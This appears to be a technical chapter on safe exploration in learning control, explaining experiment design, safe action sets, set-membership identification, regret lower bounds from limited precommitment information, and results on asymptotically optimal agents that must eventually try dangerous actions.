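*Fisher information* measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on an unknown parameter. In the wide corridor, where x′ = a·x + b·u + w, the logarithm of the probability of the next position is −(x′ − a·x − b·u)²/(2σ_w²) plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to b is u·w/σ_w². The mean square of this derivative, u²/σ_w², is the Fisher information that one step provides about b. For a and b together, the information from a whole log is V/σ_w², where V is the matrix from the least-squares analysis. Under standard conditions, the variances of unbiased estimates of a and b are at least the corresponding diagonal entries of the inverse of V/σ_w².

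To compare experiments, a designer has to reduce the information matrix to a single score. For example, one experiment might give uncorrelated errors with a variance of 0.01 for a and 0.10 for b, and another might give uncorrelated errors with a variance of 0.083 for both. The first has the smaller average variance, 0.055 against 0.083, but its variance in the worst direction is larger, 0.10 against 0.083. A third common score, the determinant of the information matrix, is highest for the experiment that leaves the smallest volume of plausible parameters, which here is the first. For safety, the worst direction often matters most. The robot that couldn't tell a dished floor from a domed one had an excellent estimate of a − 0.8b but almost no information in the direction that would determine whether it hit the wall.

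As with random steering, information grows with the square of the input. If a safety rule limits the steering commands to 0.2 instead of 1, the robot needs 25 times as many steps to estimate b equally well.

The pattern of the commands also affects how large they can safely be. Suppose the robot keeps its usual rule and adds a test command e, so that u = −0.8x + e, and the test commands may push it at most 20 centimetres off its normal course. If it holds e constant for long stretches, the displacement settles at 2b·e, which is e on the dished floor (b = 0.5) and 2e on the domed floor (b = 1). Both floors are plausible, so the robot has to allow for the domed one and keep e to at most 0.1. If it instead alternates between e and −e, each push partly cancels the last, and the displacement settles at two thirds of b·e. After a first command of 0.2, it can then use commands of 0.3, which have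 three times the amplitude of the constant command and nine times the squared amplitude.

When the commands alternate, the position soon swings in fixed proportion to the command, so only the bumps in the floor help to separate a from b. A better design would add a second frequency. The calculation also depends on b, which the robot is trying to learn. Designers therefore usually plan with the current estimate, check safety against every plausible model, and replan as the data come in.

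### A ball of safe actions

Google's data centres use fancoils, which cool hot air by blowing it past pipes of cold water. With these systems in mind, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, studied how to learn the effects of fan speed and water flow without letting the air get too warm. They assume linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and an upper limit on each variable that matters for safety. They also assume that operators know a *nominal safe action*, which keeps the system within its limits when applied constantly. Running the fans and water flow at very high levels is one such action, though it is expensive.

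If the action stays constant, the controller learns little because it can't separate the effects of fan speed and water flow. The method therefore looks for the largest safe *ball* of actions, meaning all actions within some distance δ of the nominal one. A ball is safe if every sequence of T actions from it keeps the system within its limits under every model within a distance ε of the current estimate. The controller can then choose actions from the ball at random without checking each one.

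An action can keep the system within its limits at the next step and still make a later violation unavoidable. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the first of two variables must stay below 1. At each step it halves and then increases by the value of the second variable, which the previous action has set. From (0.5, 0), an action of 1 leads to (0.25, 1), which is within the limit. One step later, the first variable reaches 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, whatever the controller does.

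To test a ball, the algorithm searches for the dynamics and the sequence of actions that together maximize a limited variable, improving one part at a time while holding the others fixed. If the result exceeds the limit, the ball is too large. The algorithm doubles δ until a ball fails, then searches between the last δ that passed and the first that failed. Because the search for the worst case is local, it can miss the true one, so a ball that passes may still contain an unsafe sequence. Lu and colleagues also derive an upper bound without this weakness, but they expect it to be quite loose and prefer the search.

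The distance ε comes from the data:

ε = σ · √( d·q / (n·λ_min) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of state variables, n is the number of steps, and q is a constant set by the confidence level. λ_min is the mean squared variation in the direction the data cover least. A single poorly covered direction therefore increases ε and shrinks the ball for all actions, including those whose effects are already clear from the data.

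Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fancoil based on a cooling system at Google, with five state variables, two inputs and 30-second steps. When the model's relative error exceeded about 2.15%, the largest ball of actions they could certify as safe contained only the nominal action. The algorithm assumes a small safe ball at the start, so in practice it requires somewhat more prior knowledge than one safe action.

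They then compared exploration in a single growing ball with exploration in up to 14. The algorithm created the additional balls around actions on the surface of existing ones and kept those with a radius above 0.2. After 20,000 steps, the actual model error was 0.0075 with one ball and 0.0045 with many. At the usual rate of improvement, exploration with one ball would need nearly three times as much data to reach the lower error. The bound ε fell to 0.0305 with one ball and 0.0224 with many, which by the formula means the additional balls raised λ_min by about 85%. The bound was still four to five times the actual error, so the algorithm, which uses the bound to decide what is safe, was more cautious than the model's accuracy required.

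Those 20,000 steps correspond to almost seven days on one fancoil, though Lu and colleagues point out that a data centre could run experiments on many fancoils at once. The researchers tested safety only in expectation. If the expected temperature is exactly at the limit, symmetric noise puts the actual temperature above it half the time.

### Exploring until the task is safe

A robot with a job to do can stop experimenting once its model is good enough for the job. Suppose the parcel robot picks up a load of unknown weight, and its total mass could be anything from 10 to 30 kilograms. With a braking force of 50 newtons and a speed of 1 metre per second, its stopping distance is between 10 and 30 centimetres. It has only 25 centimetres to stop in a loading bay, so it can't enter safely at that speed yet. But it can brake a few times on open floor to estimate its mass, and enter once it knows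 the mass is below 25 kilograms, without needing to find out whether it is 18 or 22.

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a two-phase algorithm. In the exploration phase, the robot follows safe trajectories that reduce its uncertainty. It switches to the control phase once it finds a plan that reaches the goal safely under every model still in its confidence set. Many control methods require such a plan to exist from the start. If the goal turns out to be unreachable, the safety guarantee still holds.

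The guarantee is a chance constraint on the whole run, however long it lasts. Lew and colleagues obtain it by treating unknown properties, such as a payload's mass, as fixed during the run. With high probability, the confidence sets contain the true parameters throughout learning, so one allowance for error covers every step. A method that treated the mass as independently random at each step would miss that a robot heavier than expected now will also be heavier than expected later.

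Before deployment, Lew and colleagues train a neural network on data from many related systems, such as simulations with different payloads. During deployment, the robot adjusts only the network's last layer. The predictions are linear in that layer's weights, so the robot can compute confidence sets much as it would for a linear model. The method depends on whether the training systems resemble the real one, which designers can test beforehand, but only on the systems they have. The robot must also start in a region where a known controller can keep it safe. The method doesn't require a limit on how fast the dynamics change, the constant L that caused problems for methods that extend a safe region. Lew and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation and on hardware, including a free-floating robot that mimics a spacecraft.

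### Keeping every model that fits the data

*Set-membership identification* keeps every parameter value that could have produced the data with noise no larger than an assumed limit. It requires only that limit, whereas statistical confidence sets require assumptions about how the noise is distributed.

Suppose the loaded robot has a true mass of 20 kilograms and brakes gently with 10 newtons, so it slows at 0.5 metres per second squared. Its sensor can be wrong by at most 0.1 metres per second squared. If it reads 0.55, the true deceleration is between 0.45 and 0.65, and the mass is between 15.4 and 22.2 kilograms. A second reading of 0.42 puts the mass between 19.2 and 31.3 kilograms, so the two readings together narrow it to between 19.2 and 22.2. A single hard stop at 50 newtons, with an exact reading of 2.5, would narrow it to between 19.2 and 20.8, so larger inputs help here too.

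The method never excludes the true value if the error limit is correct, but it can do so without warning if the limit is too small. Suppose the second reading is instead 0.65, an error of 0.15. The overlap is then 15.4 to 18.2 kilograms, which excludes the true mass. Because the overlap isn't empty, the robot has no sign that the limit was wrong. It would calculate that it can stop within 18.2 centimetres, when it needs 20.

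When several unknown parameters enter the dynamics linearly, each reading gives two linear inequalities, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest values of each parameter that satisfy all of them. The inputs still have to vary independently of the state. Under the rule u = −0.8x, the ranges for a and b remain wide however many readings the robot takes.

*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses set-membership identification in a planner called Dual-gatekeeper. Each time the robot replans, the planner prepares several informative trajectories, which balance the mission objective against the log determinant of an information matrix. It pairs each with a backup policy that continues the mission without exploring. In the deterministic version, the trajectory and its backup must both be safe for every parameter value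 still in the set and every disturbance up to a known limit. The trajectory must also end where the backup can safely take over.

The planner next predicts the extra cost of each informative trajectory compared with its backup, and checks that the total over the mission stays within an exploration budget. Among the trajectories that pass both checks, the robot follows the one expected to shrink the parameter set most, with a discount for longer ones. To predict this shrinkage for the drone in their tests, Naveed and colleagues use the fact that two parameter values can both remain in the set only if their predictions differ by no more than twice the error limit. For the braking robot, this means the predicted decelerations can differ by at most 0.2, which the robot can calculate before it brakes.

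The robot provably stays safe and keeps its predicted costs within budget, provided that a feasible backup exists every time it replans. Actual costs may be higher than predicted.

Their deterministic tests used a drone with an unknown drag coefficient and three layouts of obstacles. These are the times, in seconds, that it took to reach its goal:

| Method | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
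| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 |
| Learning from normal flight | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 |
| Fixed bonus for information | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 |

Most of the improvement came from updating the model during normal flight, which removed between 98.3% and 99.8% of the uncertainty without any deliberate experiments. With Dual-gatekeeper, the drone arrived 0.8 seconds sooner in the first layout and less than 0.2 seconds sooner in the other two. Dual-gatekeeper used none of its budget in the first layout and almost none in the others. The method with a fixed bonus for information reduced the uncertainty furthest but was slower than normal flight in all three layouts, because it kept improving the model's accuracy beyond what the mission needed.

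The drone's only unknown parameter was drag, which flying at speed reveals. The test therefore didn't cover the harder case in which normal operation mixes two effects, as it does for the robot in the wide corridor.

### Guarantees before and during the experiment

A designer sometimes has to decide in advance how long an experiment will last and how accurate the result must be. For this case, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and Allgöwer (2025), in *Beyond Asymptotics*, compute inputs that are sums of sine waves, with amplitudes optimised to use as little energy as possible while guaranteeing the required accuracy with high probability. The guarantee holds for a finite experiment and allows for the initial period before the system settles into a steady oscillation, whereas classical designs rely on formulas that become exact only with unlimited data.

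The theory covers stable linear systems whose parameters lie in a known set and whose noise has light tails, but it places no limit on the state. A low-energy command can still be unsafe, since in the wide corridor a steady test command moves the robot three times as far as an alternating one of the same energy. To use the method safely, a designer would have to add a limit on the response under all plausible models.

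The preprint *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) includes such a limit. It also covers stable linear systems and models the output as a weighted sum of recent inputs plus noise. At each step, the controller plans a sequence of inputs that minimises its task cost minus a bonus for information, then applies only the first input. The output, excluding measurement noise, must stay within its limits for every set of weights in an ellipsoid of plausible values.

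Suppose the output is g times the input and must stay between −1 and 1. If g could be anywhere from −1 to 5, the input can't exceed 0.2. Once the data narrow g to between 1.5 and 2.5, inputs of 0.4 are safe, and each step provides four times as much information. Learning therefore speeds up as the model improves.

A Bayesian update shrinks the ellipsoid but also moves its centre, so the new ellipsoid can extend outside the old one, and a plan that was safe for the old one may not be safe for the new one. Liu and Khosravi adopt an update only if the new ellipsoid fits inside the old one and is still large enough for the required confidence. They also require each plan to end in a set of recent inputs from which a fixed rule can keep the output safe. These conditions ensure that the controller always has a safe plan.

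The method needs neither initial data nor a safe region supplied by the designer, because the system is stable and its model gives zero output for zero input, so doing nothing is always safe. The wide corridor with a domed floor doesn't meet this condition, since a robot that stopped steering there would drift into a wall.

### How much design gains over random noise

All this planning takes computing power, and random inputs are nearly free. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, asked when planning is worth the trouble. They consider a learner with a finite list of candidate linear systems, one of which is the true one. Before the learner can identify it with an error probability of at most δ, the data must satisfy

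E[ Σ (difference between the predictions)² / σ_w² ] ≥ 2·ln( 1/(2.4δ) )

for the true system and each of its rivals. (With several state variables, the noise covariance takes the place of σ_w².) No method of analysis can get around this bound, because it limits what the data themselves contain.

For δ = 1%, the right-hand side is about 7.5. On the dished and domed floors, with u = −0.8x + e, the two predictions differ by 0.5e. When σ_w = 0.1, random steering e with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.25 to the left-hand side per step, so the robot needs at least 30 steps. If the candidate models respond differently to disturbances, the noise also adds to the left-hand side, because it moves the state without deliberate exploration.

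When the average input power is fixed, the best design concentrates it on the input pattern that separates the candidate models most clearly, while random noise spreads it evenly over all patterns. The advantage of design therefore depends on how much the patterns differ in how informative they are. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has one input and one unknown coefficient, either 0.1 or 0.2. Every input pattern is equally informative in this system, so random noise is already optimal. They then add d further inputs, which drive parts of the system that are fully known and don't affect the rest. Random noise now wastes most of its power on these parts. With d = 9, the designed input contributes ten times as much information per step as random noise.

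The designed input excites only the uncertain part of the system. It does not meet the usual condition of persistent excitation, but it still identifies the true system. Having fewer possible systems to distinguish therefore reduces both the experiments an agent must perform and the data it needs.

The algorithm picks a candidate model at random, favouring those that fit the data well, and designs the next inputs as if that model were true. This approach, called certainty equivalence, can leave a controller stuck on a wrong model. But here the inputs are chosen to distinguish the candidates, so even a design based on the wrong one tends to produce useful data. In simulations, the algorithm worked best without added noise and did about as well as a version that knew the true system.

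In simulations with four candidate systems that differed in only a few coefficients, designed inputs identified the true system much faster than random noise. With twenty candidates whose coefficients varied at random, the advantage was much smaller, and a design method that ignored the list of candidates did about as well as noise. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues conclude that the benefit of active learning, in which the learner chooses its own data, depends on the problem and can be too small to justify the computation. This fits Simchowitz and Foster's proof that random noise already achieves the best growth rate of regret in linear control. Designed inputs can still improve the constant factor, and a tenfold improvement matters when each step takes 30 seconds.

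The comparison limits the power of the inputs but not the state, and a limit on the state could favour designed inputs. In the example with nine known parts, each part keeps its previous value and adds its input, so random inputs make all nine drift increasingly far. With a total power of 1 shared among ten inputs, each part typically drifts 10 units in 1,000 steps. The designed input does not act on those parts, so only the system's own noise moves them. Open-loop random inputs would have to be weaker to keep the parts within a safety limit, which would slow learning.

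## When safe data cannot settle which model is true

Experiment design makes the best use of the experiments an agent is allowed to run, but even all of them together may provide too little evidence. In the five-cell corridor, they provide none. More often, a safe action reveals something about the danger but uses up part of the safety margin, so the agent can run out of margin before it has enough evidence to act on.

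In a recent preprint, Saligrama calculates how much reward such an agent must lose. This loss depends on the evidence the agent can gather before its first action that would be unsafe under a still-plausible model. No amount of later evidence can help it decide on that action.

### A motor with a heat budget

Saligrama's main example is a device that can absorb only a limited amount of heat. Suppose it is a motor that runs for T rounds. In each round, the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The motor's wear, θ, is 0 if it is healthy and 1 if it is worn. Its heat budget d starts at 2 and must never fall below zero:

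d′ = d − θ·u²

After each command, the controller receives a reading y = θ·u + noise, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 1. The controller starts with a known budget but can't measure how much of it is left.

If the motor is healthy, the safe oracle runs it at full power and earns 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. If the motor is worn, the squares of the commands may add up to at most 2, so the oracle does best by using the same command, u = √(2/1000) ≈ 0.045, in every round, for a total of 44.7. A controller that doesn't know which motor it has can always follow this cautious plan, but if the motor is healthy, the plan earns 955 less than the oracle.

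To earn more than 44.7, the controller has to exceed the worn motor's budget. Saligrama calls this *commitment*, which generally means the first action after which no safe continuation exists under the alternative model. Until the squared commands exceed 2, the controller can stay safe with either motor by setting all future commands to zero. After that, it is safe only if the motor is healthy. In the five-cell corridor, going right from cell 4 is a commitment against model B. The controller chooses the committing action before it sees the result, so the result can't justify the choice.

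The safety rule is a chance constraint on the whole run. With either motor, the probability of overheating may be at most η = T⁻², or one in a million when T = 1,000. A worn motor always overheats if the controller commits, so the controller may commit in at most one in a million runs with a worn motor.

### One nat available, almost fourteen needed

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how strongly data favour a true model over a rival on average. It is the expected value, under the true model, of

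ln( probability of the data under the true model / probability under the rival )

The divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural. A divergence of zero means the data have the same distribution under both models. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ, as with the corridor's range finder, the divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ².

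A command u gives an average reading of 0 from a healthy motor and u from a worn one, so it supplies u²/2 nats. *Precommitment information* is the largest KL divergence between the two models that any safe policy can achieve using only the record up to commitment, which includes the committing action but not its outcome. As in the corridor, the probabilities of the controller's own choices cancel, so the total is the sum of the readings' contributions. The squared commands before commitment add up to at most 2, so the controller can gather at most 1 nat.

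Using many small commands instead of one large one doesn't increase this total. A hundred commands of 0.1 together use one unit of heat and supply half a nat, the same as a single command of 1.

One safe rule is for the controller to commit only when the record is at least a million times more probable with a healthy motor than with a worn one. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a worn motor ever produces such a record is at most one in a million. The threshold is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats of evidence. Under any rule that keeps the risk this low and always commits when the motor is healthy, the controller must collect at least this much evidence on average from a healthy motor.

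Each round at full power provides half a nat of evidence, so 28 rounds would be enough, but a worn motor would overheat in the third round. The two models are identifiable, since even one gentle command gives slightly different readings under each. But under the safety rule, the evidence stops accumulating long before there is enough for the controller to use.

### From missing evidence to lost reward

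Saligrama's theorem shows that this shortage implies a minimum regret. Let p be the probability that the controller never commits when the motor is healthy, and let q be that probability when the motor is worn. The safety rule requires q to be at least 1 − η.

The record before commitment determines whether the controller commits, so knowing only that it committed can't provide more evidence than the record itself. If I is the precommitment information, then

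p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ I

The left-hand side is the KL divergence for a single yes-or-no outcome. If I is small, p must be close to q, and the safety rule keeps q close to 1. A standard inequality gives a simpler but weaker bound:

p ≥ ½·e^(−I) − η

With I = 1, p is at least 0.18.

A run without commitment earns at most 44.7 and any other run at most 1,000, so the regret with a healthy motor is at least p times the gap of 955, apart from a correction of 0.001. By the simpler bound, this regret is at least 176. As T grows, the available information stays at 1 nat and η approaches zero, so the regret is always at least ½·e⁻¹, or about 18%, of the gap. The gap grows in proportion to T, so the regret does too.

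The 18% figure considerably understates the loss. With no information, as in the corridor, the simpler bound shows only that the agent holds back about half the time, when in fact it must almost always hold back. Solving the original inequality for the motor gives p ≥ 0.90 at T = 1,000 and p ≥ 0.96 at T = 1,000,000. As T grows, the loss approaches the entire gap, because the permitted risk shrinks as T⁻² while the evidence does not grow. Even under a much looser rule that allowed a 1% chance of overheating over the whole run, the controller would fail to commit at least 64% of the time with a healthy motor.

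The possibility of slight wear makes the problem harder. A motor with θ = 0.08 can withstand commands whose squares add up to 25, so a controller that protects it can earn 158. But its readings are so close to those of a healthy motor that the controller can gather only 0.08 nats of information before it commits. If wear can take any value between 0 and 1, the possibility of this slightly worn motor raises the simpler bound on regret from 176 to about 390.

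Regret grows linearly only because the healthy motor has no heat limit. If the true wear is 0.1 and the alternative is 1, the oracle earns only 141 in 1,000 rounds, 97 more than the cautious plan. This gap grows as √T, so the average loss per round goes to zero, although the agent cannot close a fixed share of the gap.

The theorem doesn't require linear dynamics, Gaussian noise or a fully observed state. Applying it requires defining what counts as commitment, then bounding the probability of commitment that safety allows under the alternative, the information available before commitment, and the reward lost without commitment. The 1 nat in the example, however, depends on the Gaussian sensor and the form of the heat budget.

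### The same obstacle in linear control

Saligrama also proves linear regret for a linear system with a quadratic cost. In this system, an operator counters disturbances with two reserves, such as two generators on a power grid. One of the reserves also drains a hidden security margin by the square of the amount used, but the operator doesn't know which one. The operator observes the regulated quantity exactly and has a noisy sensor that responds only to the reserve that drains the margin.

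Suppose the first reserve is harmless. The oracle uses it freely to cancel every disturbance. The learner must treat it as if it might be the draining one, so it can use only a limited total of either reserve before it commits. Suppose also that disturbances have size 1 and vanish after one step unless countered, and that the penalty for using a reserve is 0.1 times the square of the amount used. With a margin of 0.5 and sensor noise of 1, the learner can gather at most about 1 nat of information. The theorem then implies a long-run added penalty of at least 0.17 per round for the learner, while the oracle's penalty is at most 0.1 per round.

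Other researchers have proved much better results for constrained linear systems. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, while satisfying chance constraints at every step, and Schiffer and Janson achieve the same rate in one dimension. In those problems, safe operation keeps supplying information. A robot near a wall can steer away and test its steering again, whereas the operator can't restore the hidden margin after using it. Whether an agent can learn in a linear system with a safety constraint therefore also depends on whether it can repeat its safe experiments.

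### Refilling the budget or changing the sensor

Suppose the motor cools enough to regain 0.1 units of its budget per round, up to the original 2. Over n rounds, the controller can then use 2 + 0.1n units of heat, which supply 1 + 0.05n nats. In a run of 1,000 rounds, it reaches the threshold of 13.8 nats after about 256 rounds on average, though noise can make this earlier or later. It can then commit and, if the motor is healthy, run it at full power for the remaining rounds.

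Longer runs need only slightly more evidence, because the threshold grows as 2·ln(T). For a run of a million rounds, the controller needs 27.6 nats, which takes about 530 rounds. But if the refill is very slow, the evidence can still come too late. At 0.001 units per round, reaching even 13.8 nats would take over 25,000 rounds.

A different sensor can remove the obstacle without any refill. Suppose the controller can read the remaining budget d, again with noise of 1. It runs the motor at full power for one round and then leaves it idle. A healthy motor then has 2 units left and a worn one has 1. Each reading taken while the motor is idle supplies half a nat, so 28 readings are enough, and they use no heat. The original sensor would supply nothing during this time because it responds only to the current command.

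The errors in these readings have to be independent. A constant offset does no harm if the controller also takes readings before the test, but a slow drift could look like a loss of heat budget.

The relation between heat and information also determines whether gentle tests are worthwhile. In Saligrama's example both are proportional to u², so only the total heat matters. If heat were proportional to u instead, sending a hundred times as many commands, each a hundredth the size, would produce the same heat but only a hundredth of the information. If heat were proportional to u⁴, gentle commands would be best. Spreading the two units of heat over 382 rounds would then supply 13.8 nats, enough for the controller to commit.

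For systems with deterministic dynamics, Gaussian sensor noise and a quadratic safety budget, Saligrama shows how to compute the maximum information that can be gained within the budget. It equals the budget times the largest possible ratio of information to budget used. A fixed sequence of commands achieves this maximum, so adapting the commands to sensor readings cannot increase it. If some informative command uses no budget, the information has no limit. With several budgets, convex optimization gives an upper bound that may be higher than the true maximum.

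A large amount of precommitment information doesn't guarantee success. Different policies may be informative about different alternatives, with no single safe policy that resolves them all. The controller may also know that a better way of operating is safe but be unable to move to it safely.

### Settling for a shorter list

Evidence can help the controller even if it only narrows the possibilities without identifying the true one. Saligrama considers a machine with eight components, one of which is slowly deteriorating. The machine can run normally for 36 rounds before the faulty component reaches its safety limit. In each round, the controller inspects one component and gets a reading that averages 2.5 for the faulty component and 0 for the others, with noise of 1.

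After 36 rounds, the controller has to list the components that might be faulty and divide its protective measures among them. The reward per round is 1 in normal operation and 1/k with k components on the list, and the machine fails if the faulty component isn't listed. The controller removes a component from the list only when the evidence against a fault there reaches 13.8 nats, which keeps the chance of removing the faulty component below one in a million.

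Saligrama simulated this rule 100,000 times with runs of 1,000 rounds:

| Controller | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Protects all eight components | 0.157 |
| Uses the safe list | 0.389 |
| Knows the faulty component | 1 |

The list had 3.6 components on average. It contained only the faulty component in 10.6% of runs and had two to seven components in 88.9%. The rule never removed the faulty component.

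These figures are probably well short of what a safe controller could achieve. The rule tests each component using only that component's readings. Each inspection of a sound component supplies about 3.1 nats, and 36 inspections allow only four or five per component, so the total is close to the threshold of 13.8. But since exactly one component is faulty, high readings from one are also evidence against a fault in the other seven. Using both components' readings to compare the faulty one with a sound one would supply about 28 nats on average, twice the threshold. Saligrama doesn't claim that the rule is optimal, and the theoretical minimum list size is too low to matter with these numbers.

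### When the safe action is also the experiment

The problem is easier for a vehicle that repeatedly brakes in front of a wall than for the motor. Each run starts 1 metre from the wall. The controller chooses the initial speed, which is also its reward, and then brakes as hard as it can. The unknown deceleration θ is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2θ). After each run, the controller gets a measurement of θ with noise of 0.3.

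If the true deceleration θ is 1, the oracle uses a speed of 1.41 metres per second. A controller that always allows for the worst case uses a speed of 1 and loses 0.41 per run indefinitely. Saligrama's controller estimates θ, subtracts a margin for error, and drives at the highest speed that would be safe with the reduced value. Driving faster than 1 also commits this controller to ruling out θ = 0.5, since that speed would then be unsafe. But it can first gather as much evidence as it needs, because every safe run supplies a new measurement and uses up nothing.

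The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n runs, and the loss in speed shrinks with it. Adding these losses over T runs gives regret of order √(T log T), where the logarithm comes from requiring all runs to be safe at once. The proof assumes one fixed unknown number with a known cautious direction, Gaussian measurement noise, and safe experiments that always return the system to a common starting state. Several unknown parameters, or a vehicle that can't reset, would need further analysis.

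Without the margin, the controller is unsafe no matter how much data it has. Under certainty equivalence, it treats the average measurement as the true deceleration. The errors are symmetric, so the average is too high half the time, and the vehicle then hits the wall. After 100 runs, the typical overshoot is only about 3 centimetres, but the probability of overshooting is still one half.

If the first run is safe and the controller uses certainty equivalence from then on, the vehicle is almost certain to hit the wall eventually. The chance of at least one collision is 82% by run 11 and 94% by run 101. After 100 measurements, the controller has to subtract 4.75 standard errors, or 0.14, from its estimate to reduce the risk of a collision on the next run to one in a million. This lowers the vehicle's speed by about 7%.

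In linear control without constraints, a small model error increases the control cost only slightly. Here the best speed is exactly at the safety limit, so any error in the wrong direction violates the limit. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* leaves open whether certainty equivalence can achieve √T regret in constrained linear systems.

### Why safety sometimes costs almost nothing

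In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) studied an agent that first explores without any reward and must afterwards find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward the designer chooses. The agent therefore needs data about every part of the environment that could matter. They found that a safety constraint during exploration increases the number of runs required only by a constant factor, which seems to contradict the example of the motor.

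Their constraint limits the expected total cost of each run to τ. The agent also starts with a safe *baseline policy*, whose expected cost is known to be at most τ − κ for a known slack κ > 0. Every run starts from the same state.

Together, these assumptions let the agent try almost anything occasionally. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the baseline costs 0.05. In 5% of its runs, the agent can follow a policy with an expected cost of 1. If it follows the baseline in the rest, the average is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975. The agent doesn't have to know in advance whether the risky policy is safe, because costs are scaled so that no run can cost more than 1.

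The algorithm, SWEET, follows the baseline until its model predicts the baseline's cost accurately. It then tries the policy with the greatest uncertainty among those whose predicted cost, plus an allowance for model error, is within the limit. It stops when none of these policies has much uncertainty left, and by then the model is accurate even for policies outside this set. The proof works by mixing the baseline with any other policy. If the other policy were still highly uncertain, a mixture with a small enough share of it would be safe to try and still noticeably uncertain, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

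In an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per run, exploration without constraints needs on the order of HS²A/ε² runs to reach accuracy ε, up to logarithmic factors. If safety applies only during exploration, Huang and colleagues prove that

(HS²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

runs are enough. Here Δ is the difference between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. If ε is much smaller than κ, the slack of the baseline hardly matters, and the constraint multiplies the number of runs by 1/Δ².

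Whether this is "nearly no additional" data depends on Δ, which can't be larger than the limit τ. With a limit of 0.5 and a policy that has zero safety cost, the factor is 4. With a limit of 0.01 it is at least 10,000, and with a limit of one in a million it is at least a trillion. The factor comes from an upper bound on the data needed, so the actual increase may be smaller. For *low-rank* environments, which have many states but dynamics with a simpler hidden structure, the bound also multiplies the main term by 1/κ².

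Suppose the motor satisfied these assumptions, so that every run began with a cool, intact motor and the limit was 0.01 expected overheatings per run. Leaving the motor idle would be a safe baseline with zero expected overheatings. Like the corridor robot with a cost budget, the controller could risk overheating the motor in one run in a hundred, and a single run of 28 rounds at full power would provide 14 nats. Under Saligrama's rule, by contrast, the permitted probability of overheating covers the motor's whole life, and there is no new motor afterwards.

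The two theorems are therefore compatible. Saligrama notes that the lower bound doesn't apply to rules that set a budget for cumulative violations, because those rules don't have to make commitment rare under the alternative. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) studies decisions with unknown linear safety limits, and Saligrama cites it as a case in which a violation budget allows exploration near the boundary and makes near-optimal learning possible. Huang and colleagues state that an agent without prior information can't avoid violations while it explores. Their phrase "zero constraint violation" means that, with high probability, no policy the agent uses has an expected cost above the limit, so individual runs can still end in an accident.

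Slack also matters when the agent has to earn reward while learning. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent uses a known safe policy whenever it can't certify a better one. Over K runs, the bound on the regret from using the safe policy is proportional to log K divided by the square of that policy's slack, and the bound on the remaining regret grows as √K. Halving the slack therefore quadruples the first bound but doesn't change the long-run growth rate of the total.

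An agent can also sometimes learn under hard constraints. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) requires safety at every step, not just on average. Earlier work on this problem assumed that the agent knows a safe action in every state. The 2025 algorithm starts from a known safe policy and randomly samples nearby actions that are also safe. Because the environment is linear in known features, these small variations also provide information about larger ones. Unlike the motor, the agent can repeat them without using up its safety margin.

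### Agents that have to succeed in every environment

Saligrama requires the agent to be safe under every plausible model and calculates the reward it loses. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) instead requires the agent to eventually perform well in every environment, and examines what happens to such an agent.

The agent acts in one endless run with no resets. Its environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including environments that change over time or hide part of their state. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. This is a weak standard, because past mistakes don't count against the agent. A robot that has fallen into a pit can still meet it by doing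 as well as possible from there.

Even this weak standard requires the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose the parcel robot drives off a low step five times, gains nothing and never does it again. Another possible environment is identical except that a sixth attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The robot has the same experience in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never gets the reward in the second. This contradicts the assumption that it performs well in every environment.

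The argument assumes that the agent cannot already obtain near-maximal reward in the true environment, because an agent that could would lose nothing by ignoring other possibilities. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, the argument implies that the agent must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

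Some of those courses of action are dangerous. If one has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. The theorem therefore states that, with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capacity before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time.

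The word "incapacitated" fits some cases better than others. A robot behind a permanent railing can no longer fall down the stairs, but it may still deliver parcels well. Cohen and colleagues say the term wouldn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself. The theorem gives no timescale, so it doesn't show that destruction is likely within any particular working life.

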